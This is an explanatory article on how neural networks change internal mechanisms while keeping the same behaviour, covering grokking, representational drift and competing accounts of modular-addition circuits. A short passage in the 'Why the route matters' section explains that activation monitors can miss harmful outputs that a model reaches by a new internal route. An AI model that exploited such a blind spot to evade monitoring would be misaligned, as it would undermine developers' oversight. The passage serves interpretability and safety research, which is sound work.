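# When a model solves a familiar task by an unfamiliar internal route

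## What does it mean to do the same task by a different internal route?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs fit a set of examples, but nobody writes down the steps the finished network uses to turn an input into an output. Different steps can produce the same output, so a network can keep giving the same answers while the computation behind them changes. This can happen while the network is being trained, when developers later adapt it to a new purpose, or when it switches between using facts in its prompt and facts stored in its weights.

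Two programs can add the same numbers by different internal routes. One looks up the answer in a table that holds the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. The other adds the units, carries a one if their sum exceeds nine, and then adds the tens. Both answer every question in the table correctly, so no test made up of those questions can show which program is running. Altering the programs internally can reveal the difference, because changing the stored entry for 27 + 15 makes the first program get only that sum wrong, while breaking the carrying step makes the second get every sum that needs a carry wrong.

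*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (Lžičař, 2026) measures the difference between using a table and using a single rule for modular addition, which is addition that wraps round at some number p, as the hours on a clock wrap round at twelve. For each of the p² pairs of inputs, a network gives a score to each of the p possible answers. Adding the same amount to all p scores doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so there are only p − 1 independent ways to change the predictions for each pair. In a table, the scores for one pair can change without affecting any other pair, which gives p²(p − 1) independent ways to change the predictions overall. A single rule for every pair allows only p − 1. For p = 11, that is 1,210 for the table and 10 for the rule, although both make identical predictions with identical confidence.

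We cannot tell from the count which implementation a given network has learned, because the count depends on which internal changes the investigator allows. Lžičař obtained 1,210 from an ordinary trained network and 10 from the same network after allowing only changes that all pairs share. For smaller values of p, untrained networks with random weights gave the same counts as trained ones. The argument does establish that a network's predictions alone do not determine its mechanism.

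Inputs and outputs sometimes reveal nothing about the internal route. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents two tiny networks that respond to any input with the same probabilities after the same delay. In one, the signal reaches the output through every other unit, while in the other it travels along a single path. An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output at that delay cannot gain any evidence about which network is which, however many trials they run. Recording one interior unit brings the odds in favor of the correct network to 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

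### A definition

A *mechanism*, or route, is the internal computation by which a model gets from an input to its output. A *mechanism shift* is a change in that computation that leaves the model's behaviour on the same inputs unchanged. More precisely, let M and M′ be two states of a model, and let D be a distribution of inputs. A mechanism shift has occurred if M(x) = M′(x) for inputs x drawn from D, but M and M′ reach that output by different internal steps.

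Both halves of this definition are less precise in practice than they look. "The same behaviour" can mean identical outputs, as in Lžičař's example, but researchers studying language models often accept roughly equal accuracy. That is a weaker standard, since two models that each score 97% may fail on different questions. Whether something counts as "a different computation" depends on how much detail one considers. Every adjustment to the weights alters some arithmetic, so a definition that counted each adjustment as a new mechanism would be useless. Researchers disagree about how large a difference must be to count as a different mechanism.

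Before language models existed, the vision scientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves (the computational level) from the representations and steps it uses to solve it (the algorithmic level). *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) applies Marr's levels to experiments that use AI models as stand-ins for human subjects, and warns that a model can match people at the computational level but differ from them at the algorithmic level. Modular addition is again an example. People might do it with simple carries, but a small network learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood that strategy only in retrospect, as Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

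### What a mechanism shift is not

Suppose users of the table program start asking for sums of three-digit numbers. The program fails because the inputs are new, although its mechanism is unchanged. Machine-learning researchers call this change in inputs a distribution shift. It differs from a mechanism shift, though it often reveals a difference in mechanism.

A change in behaviour is easier to exclude. If a network gets better or worse at addition, it has learned or forgotten something, and ordinary testing will detect that. Its computation has usually changed too, but nobody needs to look inside to know that something happened.

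*Representational drift* is much easier to confuse with a mechanism shift. The term comes from neuroscience, where long-term recordings showed that individual neurons gradually change what they respond to while the animal goes on behaving as before. van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues (2025), in *Learning continually with representational drift*, carry the idea over to artificial networks. They define drift as a change in how a network represents a task without a change in its performance on that task. They also require the changes to accumulate, which excludes noise that moves the activity about and lets it return. (The *activations* of an artificial network, the counterpart of neural activity, are the numbers it computes internally while it processes an input.)

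A two-layer network with no non-linear steps shows how drift is possible. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) analyses this case exactly. The network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get hidden activations h = W₁x, then multiplies those by a second matrix W₂ to get the output. If W₁ is replaced with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is any invertible matrix, the hidden activations change from h to Qh, but the output stays the same because W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x.

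A network can add two inputs by copying each into its own hidden unit and summing the units. Given 3 and 4, the hidden units hold 3 and 4 and the output is 7. If we double the weight going into the first unit and halve the weight coming out of it, the hidden units hold 6 and 4, and the output is still 7. Anyone who had learned to read the first input directly off the first unit would now report 6 instead of 3.

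Braun and colleagues simulated a long series of such changes and found that a linear decoder, fitted to the hidden activations at the start, soon failed. They found similar freedom in a non-linear network that classifies handwritten digits. They rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images to form a picture of two elephants, and the network still assigned every training image to the same class as before. Drift also occurs in less contrived training. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026), networks learned one task after another while rehearsing examples of the earlier ones. They kept their performance on the early tasks, but their internal representations of those tasks grew less and less like the originals.

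In the arithmetic example, the network adds by the same two steps before and after the change, and only the code in which it holds the numbers is new. Multiplying the new activations by Q⁻¹ recovers the old ones, which accounts for the whole difference. No such translation turns a lookup table into a carrying procedure. Van der Veldt and colleagues define drift more broadly, without requiring the computation to stay the same, so some of what they would call drift is also a mechanism shift. An observer who knows only that the activations have changed cannot tell whether the computation changed or only the encoding. The table below uses the narrower sense, in which drift changes the encoding but not the computation.

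| Event | Inputs | Behaviour | Encoding | Computation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution shift | change | may fail on the new inputs | same | same |
| Learning or forgetting | same | changes | usually changes | usually changes |
| Representational drift | same | same | changes | same |
| Mechanism shift | same | same | usually changes | changes |

### The parts of a transformer, and how researchers look inside

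Most of the experiments on language models use transformers, the dominant design. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers to predict the next token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the parts as follows.

The *residual stream* is the running list of numbers at each token's position. Every component reads from it and adds its output to it, so the stream after any layer is the token's initial encoding plus all the outputs added so far. Because the outputs are summed, researchers can examine one component's contribution separately.

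An *attention head* moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how much weight to give the other tokens it has access to, then copies a weighted mixture of their information into that token's position. A layer contains several heads working in parallel.

An *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the list of numbers at that position into a much longer one, applies a non-linear function and compresses the result. Researchers have linked MLPs to the retrieval of stored facts, among other things.

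A *circuit* is a small part of a network's components and connections that reproduces most of the network's performance on a task. The standard example is a circuit that completes repeated patterns, such as predicting C after the sequence A B C A B. In a two-layer transformer built from attention alone, one head records at each position which token came just before it. At the second B, a head in the next layer finds the position where the preceding token was B. That position holds C, so the head copies C forward as the prediction. Circuits found in practice are usually less clear-cut. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

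*Ablation* means removing a component's contribution, for example by setting its activation to zero or to its average, and measuring the effect on the output. If performance falls, that is evidence that the model relied on the component, but unchanged performance is weaker evidence that it didn't, because another pathway may have compensated.

*Activation patching* replaces a component's activation with its value from another run. Suppose a model answers "Ann" to one prompt and "Tom" to another. If copying one head's activation from the second run into the first changes the answer to "Tom", that head carries information that determines which name the model gives.

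A *linear probe* is a small classifier that reads a property, such as whether a sentence is about a person, from a weighted sum of a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, since later layers may ignore it. A probe on its own tests only for correlation, while ablation and patching test for cause and effect. A probe can therefore keep working after the mechanism it seemed to track is gone, and it can stop working when only the encoding has changed.

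### Three ways for the route to change

**A model's weights change during training.** Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, and researchers can examine each one. In one study, He and colleagues examined checkpoints of Pythia-160m, a small language model with twelve layers of twelve attention heads. The model had to complete sentences such as "After Ann and Tom left the shop, Tom handed the bag to" with the name that occurs only once, in this case Ann. For each head, they replaced its output with its output from a prompt that had a different answer, and counted how often the model switched to that answer.

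In the most closely followed training run, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end. Over that stretch, the share of prompts on which the best single head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%, a change that an accuracy test would have almost entirely missed. The smallest set of heads found to carry the answer on more than 90% of prompts changed size twelve times, ranging from one head to five. Those set sizes call for some caution, because a head that slips from 91% to 89% changes the count though its behaviour has barely changed, and a search may miss a smaller set. The fall from 93% to 29% does not depend on a threshold or on a search through combinations. Grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples later comes to handle new ones, and fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further, also belong in this category.

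**The context changes while the weights stay fixed.** A language model asked for the capital of France may retrieve "Paris" from its weights. If the prompt also includes an encyclopaedia entry on France, the model may copy "Paris" from the entry instead. Using information or examples in the prompt to do a task, without changing the weights, is called *in-context learning*. It fits the definition of a mechanism shift only loosely, because the question and answer stay the same but the longer prompt is strictly a different input. Experimenters often make the prompt contradict what the model has stored, so that the answer shows which source the model used. But the answer then changes along with its source, so the case that best fits the definition is one where the prompt and the stored information agree.

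**A fixed model can take different routes on different inputs.** A person may know 6 × 7 by heart but have to work out 46 × 37. Similarly, a trained model may recall some answers and compute others, with no change in its weights and no added context. Here we compare routes across inputs, and the behaviour that stays the same is success at the task as a whole. Many methods for finding circuits average a component's importance over a set of prompts, which can make two routes look like one circuit. More recent methods look for a circuit on a single prompt, and Barez and colleagues note that the relevant computation may vary substantially between complex everyday queries.

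### Why the route matters

Routes that give the same results on familiar inputs can give different results on new ones. The carrying program can also add 120 + 45, but the table program has no entry for it. *Position* (2026), a paper on the use of complex models in science, describes a simulation in which several kinds of model trained on the same data made almost identical predictions within the range of that data but substantially different ones outside it. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it. Such a classifier would score perfectly on a test set of anglers' photographs but might fail to identify the same fish in a river. Some routes do give the same result on every possible input, but a good score on familiar inputs cannot show whether two routes are like this.

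The other reason concerns safety. Sharkey and colleagues say that one goal of interpretability is to monitor AI systems for signs of cognition linked to dangerous behaviour. One way to do this is to run a probe on a deployed model as an *activation monitor*, which flags inputs or outputs of concern. Developers fit the probe to activations from the routes the model uses at the time. If the model later produces the same kind of harmful output by a route that bypasses those activations, the monitor may not flag it. Behavioural tests would give developers no reason to refit the probe, because the outputs would look the same as before.

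Representational drift can cause the same failure even when the old computation is intact. According to Barez and colleagues, a probe trained at one checkpoint works less well at another, and if a model keeps learning after release, its safety evaluation describes an earlier version than the one in use. A monitor will still work after a change of route, however, if the new route produces the information the monitor relies on in the same part of the network, encoded in the same way.

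## How does the route change when a network groks?

A network *groks* when it fits its training examples early, keeps failing on new ones for a long time, and then starts to get the new ones right, with no change to its data or settings. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022, in small transformers trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic. The network answers nearly all its training examples correctly both during the delay and after it, but by the end it computes those answers in a different way.

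Grokking is the cleanest case of a mechanism shift. If we take D in the definition to be the set of training examples, the inputs and answers stay the same. Behaviour on new examples does change, which is how researchers noticed grokking. In some of these networks, researchers have also worked out the final computation almost completely, so they can track it as it replaces the earlier one.

### Adding by rotation

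Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, took apart a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. Its input is two numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and it gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They also used *weight decay*, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the test pairs stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it rose to nearly 100%. (An epoch is one pass through the training examples, which here meant one update of the weights.)

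The finished network adds by rotating around a circle. On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30°, so 8 is a turn of 240° and 6 is a turn of 180°. Together they make 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, or 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2. Wrapping around needs no extra step because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

The network represents these turns with sines and cosines:

1. The embedding, which turns each input number into a list of activations, converts a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b into cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k is the frequency.
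2. The attention heads and the MLP combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle. For the cosine, the identity is cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b − c)). This is largest when c is the correct sum, because the remaining angle is then zero or a whole number of turns.

With a single frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the closest wrong ones. On the 12-hour dial with k = 1, the right answer scores cos 0° = 1 and its neighbours score cos 30° = 0.87. Adding a second wave with k = 5, which turns 150° per hour, raises the right answer's score to 2, while no wrong answer scores more than 1. With 113 numbers, the gap at any single frequency is much smaller, because some wrong answer scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), whose waves add up at the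 right answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

Regular patterns in the weights first suggested this account, and ablation then tested it by removing parts of the output scores and checking the network's *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. Loss is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss considerably. Removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. Later work named the network's procedure the Clock and disputed how many networks use it rather than a related procedure called the Pizza.

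### Two losses that track the replacement

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two altered versions of the loss to measure how much of the network's performance already came from rotation earlier in training.

*Restricted loss* is the loss computed from only the part of the output scores that depends on a + b at the five frequencies, plus a constant. It is low when rotation alone is enough to produce the right answers.

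*Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after the five frequencies are removed and everything else is kept. Removing them does little damage to a network that has memorised its answers, because memorised scores are spread thinly over all frequencies, but it does great damage to a network that uses rotation. A rise in excluded loss therefore means that the network has come to depend on rotation for examples it used to answer from memory.

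| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

The network changed its route mainly during the period shown in the middle row. For 8,000 epochs, training and test loss stayed flat while the network went from answering the training pairs by memory to answering them largely by rotation. The change was gradual, so both routes must have contributed to the same answers for much of that time.

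The jump in test accuracy came later, during cleanup, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorised solution. Accuracy probably lagged because the memorised part still added wrong scores on pairs outside the training set, and these outweighed the scores from a rotation circuit that already worked.

### Why training replaces a route that works

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the change in a network that already gets every training example right to the size of the weights its circuits need. The usual loss for this kind of task keeps falling as the right answer's score grows, even when the answer is already correct, so reducing the loss pushes the weights up, while weight decay pushes them down. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces large scores from small weights. Suppose the memorising circuit needs weights of total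 size 30 to give the right answer a score of 10, and the general circuit needs only 20. Training can then keep the score and reduce the weight decay penalty by weakening the memorising circuit and strengthening the general one.

The general circuit also has to be slower to learn, or there would be no delay. Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which they could set each circuit's speed and efficiency. It grokked when the general circuit was both slower and more efficient. It never generalised when the general circuit was less efficient, and it generalised straight away when the two circuits were equally fast.

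Which circuit needs less weight depends on the number of training examples. Memorising one more example takes more weight, whereas a general rule already covers it. There should therefore be a *critical dataset size*, below which memorising needs less weight and above which the rule does. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorised, and others on enough data that nearly all of the output came from rotation. The weight needed for a given score grew with dataset size in the memorising networks and stayed flat in those that used rotation.

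The theory also led to an untested prediction. If developers continue training a grokked network on fewer examples than the critical size, memorization becomes the more efficient route again, and the network should return to it. Varma and colleagues observed this and called it *ungrokking*. Test accuracy fell from near-perfect to near zero over a narrow range of dataset sizes. As they had also predicted, the strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on the dataset size at which accuracy fell. The retraining only removed examples, so the network lost a general route that still worked on every example that remained.

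They found weaker evidence for *semi-grokking*, in which the two circuits are about equally efficient and the network ends up with a mixture of both. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples, at least six finished with middling test accuracy, including one at 83%. The theory allows this outcome but doesn't require it.

A network can also lose its general route without any reduction in its training data. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*. Prakash and Martin trained an image classifier on 1,000 handwritten digits for about ten million steps. Long after the classifier had grokked, its test accuracy collapsed while its training accuracy stayed perfect.

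### What later work changed

The main weakness of the efficiency account is that it relies on weight decay, but earlier experiments had already produced grokking without it. Varma and colleagues conceded this and suggested that gradient descent, the procedure that updates the weights, also favors efficient solutions.

More recent results suggest that the importance of weight decay varies with the network and the loss. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, trained a small MLP on addition modulo 97 with mean-squared error, which penalises scores for overshooting their target and so doesn't reward making them ever larger. The MLP grokked at about step 12,700 with no weight decay and at about step 13,400 with a weight decay of 0.1. Their one-layer transformer, trained with the usual loss, fit the theory much better. At a weight decay of 1.0, 14 of 15 runs grokked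 within 25,000 steps, but none of six did at 0.1 or 0.3. The efficiency account still looks right for networks like the ones Varma and colleagues studied, but it can't be the whole explanation of grokking.

Mehendale and Chopra also tested a rival idea, that networks grok because training pushes them towards simpler weight matrices. They measured simplicity by *effective rank*, roughly the number of independent directions in which a matrix acts strongly. All their transformers had memorised the training pairs by step 250, and those that grokked reached 95% test accuracy between steps 6,500 and 21,000. Effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after that point, whether a run grokked early or late. Limiting the rank from the start didn't bring generalisation forward, and limiting the rank of the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from generalising at all. The simplification therefore follows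 from grokking, or at least accompanies it, rather than causing it. The weights also keep reorganising after test accuracy is already high, when neither training nor test examples would reveal the change.

### Do internal measures give early warning?

In the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, restricted loss began to fall well before test loss did, which raised the hope that people could detect a coming change by examining a network's internals. However, they calculated restricted loss with frequencies taken from the finished network, and they said they had no way to predict when the jump would occur.

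The same measure gives almost no warning on a different task, even though the correct rule is known from the start. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, trained networks to say whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity. The rule forms a checkerboard over the grid of all pairs, so they could separate the part of the output that followed it. In the four runs they examined, at least 5,000 epochs passed between fitting the training examples and generalising, but restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before test loss. An older measure, the strength of the checkerboard pattern in the last hidden layer, also stayed near zero until the network was about to generalise.

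Lin and Wang did find a change much earlier by disturbing training. They raised or lowered the weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it, and recorded how much sooner or later the network generalised. Early in the delay, the size of the disturbance was not consistently related to the change in timing. Later, larger increases reliably made the network generalise sooner, and larger decreases made it generalise later. This pattern appeared roughly 4,000 epochs before test accuracy reached 90%, when accuracy was still no better than guessing.

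It would be hard to use as an alarm, though. The ordering only becomes visible after the disturbed copies have generalised, and the study needed 239,260 of them across three tasks. The even-or-odd runs it used were also unusual, since only 105 of 1,000 had a long enough delay and a sharp enough jump to qualify.

### Measures that do not need the algorithm

For most networks nobody knows the final algorithm, so a useful warning would have to rely on something more general. *ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) proposes the inter/intra-class distance ratio. The method takes the activations just before the output for held-out examples and groups them by correct answer. It then divides the average squared distance between group centres by the average squared distance of examples from their own group's centre. If these averages are 6 and 3, the ratio is 2. The ratio should rise when the network begins to represent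 different questions with the same answer similarly.

Golwala raised a flag when the ratio reached 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Over eight runs on modular multiplication, the flag came 950 ± 250 steps before test accuracy reached 95%, which is close to the end of the rise. The network may already have begun generalising when the flag came. In a separate set of five runs, test accuracy 200 steps after the flag was already between 7% and 99%, compared with about 1% for guessing.

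The lead also varied widely with the task. It was 14,800 steps in a single run on combining permutations (reorderings of five objects). On modular multiplication, the lead was zero when the training set contained half of all pairs, and the flag came 500 steps late when it contained 40%.

Truong and colleagues use *spectral entropy*, which measures how evenly a network's activations vary across the available directions. If the activations have d directions and a share pₖ of the variation lies along direction k, then

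H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_d log p_d) / log d.

If four directions have equal shares, H is 1. If two of the four hold half each, H is 0.5, and if one holds everything, H is 0. Truong and colleagues found that H fell as their transformers learned modular addition. In all ten runs, H dropped sharply before the network generalised, by an average of 1,020 steps. The networks generalised at step 14,360 on average.

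They also report a critical value of 0.609, but this is the average entropy at the moment the ten networks generalised, so an observer would need earlier runs of the same task to know it. Their formula for the time remaining before generalisation has a 95% margin of about 6,000 steps either way. They report a much smaller average error, about 4%, for a forecast made just before generalisation. When the task was combining permutations, the same drop gave advance notice in only five of ten runs.

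There is better evidence that the fall in entropy is connected to grokking. Truong and colleagues kept the entropy up during training by mixing each example's activations slightly with another's, and the networks generalised about 5,000 steps later than without it. They acknowledge that the mixing could also have slowed learning in other ways.

### False alarms

A signal that precedes every case of grokking is still a poor warning if it also appears in networks that never generalise. In an MLP that Truong and colleagues trained for 80,000 steps, spectral entropy fell from 0.76 to 0.15, far below the supposed critical value, but test accuracy stayed near zero. Mehendale and Chopra found the same problem with a measure of how periodic the hidden units are, which rose before their networks grokked but also rose in every network that didn't. All eight of the runs behind Golwala's 950-step figure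 generalised, so we can't estimate a false-alarm rate from them.

*Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tests its detector on five runs that grokked and twelve that did not. It reports an AUROC of about 0.93, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that the detector ranked every run that grokked above every run that did not. With only 60 such pairs to compare, changing the order of a few would noticeably change the score.

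*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) set stricter conditions. A method had to commit to an alarm during training, and Howe also counted its alarms on runs where the ability never appeared. On 466 grokking runs, a spectral measure that needed no labels first appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it then failed a test whose rules Howe had fixed in advance. It raised false alarms on new runs that could not generalise, and much of what it had detected was the experimenters' interventions rather than approaching generalisation.

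Forecasts did much better when they used a known part of the circuit. Howe trained 30 small language models that learn to continue repeated patterns. In the two-head circuit described in the last section, the head that records the preceding token forms before the head that copies. The models acquired the ability in almost exactly the order in which their recording heads appeared (a rank correlation of 0.977). The typical warning was 975 steps, or about 15% of training.

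Even this signal failed when the recording head had another use. In an artificial language where knowing the preceding token helps prediction even without copying, the head formed in all ten models that were unable to learn the copying, causing a false alarm each time. Also requiring an early trace of the copying behaviour removed these false alarms.

The methods ask for quite different things of the person using them:

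| Measure | Must the final algorithm be known? | What else it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted and excluded loss | Yes, including the frequencies for modular addition | Saved checkpoints |
| Periodicity of hidden units | Only that it uses periodic patterns | No labels |
| Distance ratio (ILDR) | No | Held-out examples with correct answers |
| Spectral entropy | No | Earlier runs of the task, to set the critical value |
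| Weight-decay disturbances | No | Many copies, trained until they generalise |
| Preceding-token head | Yes, in part | Models that cannot learn the ability, to check for false alarms |

### Predicting the time from the settings

It is also possible to ignore the inside of the network and predict the delay from the training settings. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tried 384 combinations of settings for small MLPs on modular addition and division. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps. The time T that they took roughly followed

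T ∝ H^−0.27 × D^−2.04 × η^−0.50 × λ^−0.64,

where H is the width of the network, D is the fraction of all pairs in the training set, η is the learning rate (the size of each update) and λ is the weight decay. Doubling the data made generalisation come about four times sooner, while doubling the width made it come only 1.2 times sooner. For settings left out of the fit, the prediction was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. That is good enough for planning a training run, but it does not say when the route inside a particular network is changing.

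The results don't support Kataria's further proposal of a sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1.0, below which memorising would be stable however long training lasted. At least 105 of the 297 runs that generalised were below that boundary, because only 192 of the 384 combinations had a weight decay of 1.0 or more. Varma and colleagues expected the strength of weight decay to affect how long grokking takes, but not which circuit is more efficient, so some of the runs that Kataria counts as stuck may have needed more than 150,000 steps.

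The total size of the weights does not reliably mark the transition, though it has often looked like a simple sign of it because weight decay shrinks the weights. In the 14 runs where Kataria could compare memorisation with generalisation, the total had fallen by generalisation to a median of 42% of its value at memorisation. But in Lin and Wang's even-or-odd task it stayed within about 4% of its starting value for most of the delay, and in Mehendale and Chopra's MLP it grew throughout. In Golwala's runs it fell, but crossed the alarm threshold about 450 steps after the network had generalised.

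## When do two circuits count as two different mechanisms?

Few people would deny that a grokking network changes its mechanism when it goes from a lookup table to a rotation around a circle, because the two have so little in common. The judgment is harder when both procedures are general rules, or when the only known difference is that an automated search picked out different components. Two researchers can then study the same pair of networks, make no mistakes, and still disagree because one compares the individual steps and the other compares the overall strategy.

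### The Clock and the Pizza

The best-studied example is again modular addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) claimed that networks learn two different algorithms for it. They trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and another with attention fixed to give both inputs equal weight. Both networks reached 100% accuracy and placed the numbers around circles, as in the rotation algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had found.

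Zhong and colleagues called that algorithm the *Clock*. Ordinary attention can do the multiplication it needs, but fixed attention can only average. The network with fixed attention used another method, which they called the *Pizza*:

1. It places a and b on a circle at the angles wa and wb, as the Clock does.
2. It averages the two positions. The midpoint lies inside the circle, on the line through the centre at the angle w(a + b)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|.
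3. It doubles the angle to get w(a + b). An MLP can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t.
4. It compares the result with the angle of each possible answer c.

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on the same line, so the possible answers divide the disc into slices, hence the name. At a single frequency, the two algorithms give answer c these scores:

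Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two inputs are. On the 12-hour dial, where w is 30°, the midpoint of 8 and 6 is at 210°. Doubling that gives 420°, the same total the Clock gets by adding 240° and 180°. Because the inputs are two hours apart, the Pizza's signal is |cos 30°| ≈ 0.87 times the Clock's.

A Pizza with one frequency can't add numbers that are opposite each other on the dial, such as 8 and 2. The factor is |cos 90°| = 0, so every answer gets a score of zero. The midpoint of 8 and 2 is the centre of the dial, which has no angle to double. The midpoint of 7 and 1 is also the centre, even though 8 + 2 is 10 and 7 + 1 is 8. A Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for every pair, including opposite ones.

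No two hours on a 59-hour dial are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still get weak scores. The network compensates by using several frequencies, since numbers nearly opposite at one frequency are usually closer together at another. When Zhong and colleagues left the fixed-attention network with only one of its circles, it got 32.8% of sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles. With one circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular distances between the inputs. The accuracy of the network with ordinary attention did not depend on that distance.

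They built two measures from these differences. *Gradient symmetry* is how similarly an answer's score responds to small changes in the position of either input. It was 99% for the fixed-attention network and 33% for the other. *Distance irrelevance* is the spread of the right answer's score among pairs the same distance apart, divided by its spread over all pairs. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network, whose scores depended heavily on distance, and 0.85 for the other.

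Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between fixed and ordinary. As attention became freer, the networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at freer attention settings. Some may have been hybrids, with Clocks at some frequencies and Pizzas at others. Many were neither, since only about a third of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles.

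### A Pizza with the scores of a Clock

In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) examined a network with fixed attention, which should have used the Pizza mechanism. They fitted the Clock and Pizza formulas to its scores. The Clock formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86, where 1 is a perfect fit.

The reason was a correction that neither formula includes. Most neurons responded mainly at one frequency and weakly at double that frequency. The weak response adds a term proportional to

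−cos(w(a − b)) × cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 8 and 2 on the 12-hour dial, −cos 180° is 1, so the correction supports the right answer where the Pizza's signal is zero. For 8 and 6 it is −0.5, which slightly weakens an answer that the main signal already supports strongly. When Yip and colleagues considered only the part of the MLP that computes absolute values, the result reversed, with an R² of 0.99 for the Pizza formula and 0.85 for the Clock. The main calculation was a Pizza, although the final scores alone suggested a Clock.

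### One strategy, or one geometry?

Two later papers argue that the Clock and the Pizza are really the same, but they mean different things by it.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that both follow one strategy, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem applies when a modulus is a product of numbers with no common factor, such as 12 = 3 × 4. For 8 + 6 on the dial, the sum 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10, and only 2 is on both lists.

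This can't work exactly for 59, which is prime. But a neuron that follows a wave is active for a group of answers near the wave's peaks, and combining groups from several frequencies can still identify one answer. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In trained networks, the number grew in the same way, whether or not attention was fixed. In MLPs with up to four layers, they also replaced the neurons with fitted waves without losing accuracy. Transformers fit the account less well, because their later layers also contain waves in the sum a + b.

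McCracken and colleagues compare the strategy to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which programmers can write with different data structures. They accept that the underlying circuits may be very different. They have therefore shown that the circuits share a strategy, but only in a very general sense, since they note in their proof that any neuron with a wave-shaped response fits the description. The description would cover the Clock and the Pizza even if they had no steps in common, but not a lookup table, whose scores don't follow a few waves. At this level of description, grokking still counts as a mechanism shift, but a switch from Pizza to Clock does not.

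Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make a stronger claim, that the Clock does not occur in practice. They looked at the signals that enter the MLP. At a given frequency, each neuron receives approximately

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ),

where the phases φ and ψ set the positions of the two waves' peaks. If every neuron has equal phases, the signals depend on only two quantities, cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. These are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, so the signals form a disc. If the phases are unrelated, the signals depend on four quantities and form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. In a Clock, every pair would lie on the edge of a circle, and neither case allows that.

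Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza. In both, the signals at the frequency they examined formed a disc, and two directions explained more than 99% of the variation. They then trained hundreds of networks and recorded which pair of inputs each neuron responded to most. The two numbers were usually equal or nearly equal, with both ordinary and fixed attention, as expected if the phases match. The same method showed a torus in an MLP that received the two inputs side by side rather than already added, so it can detect a different geometry.

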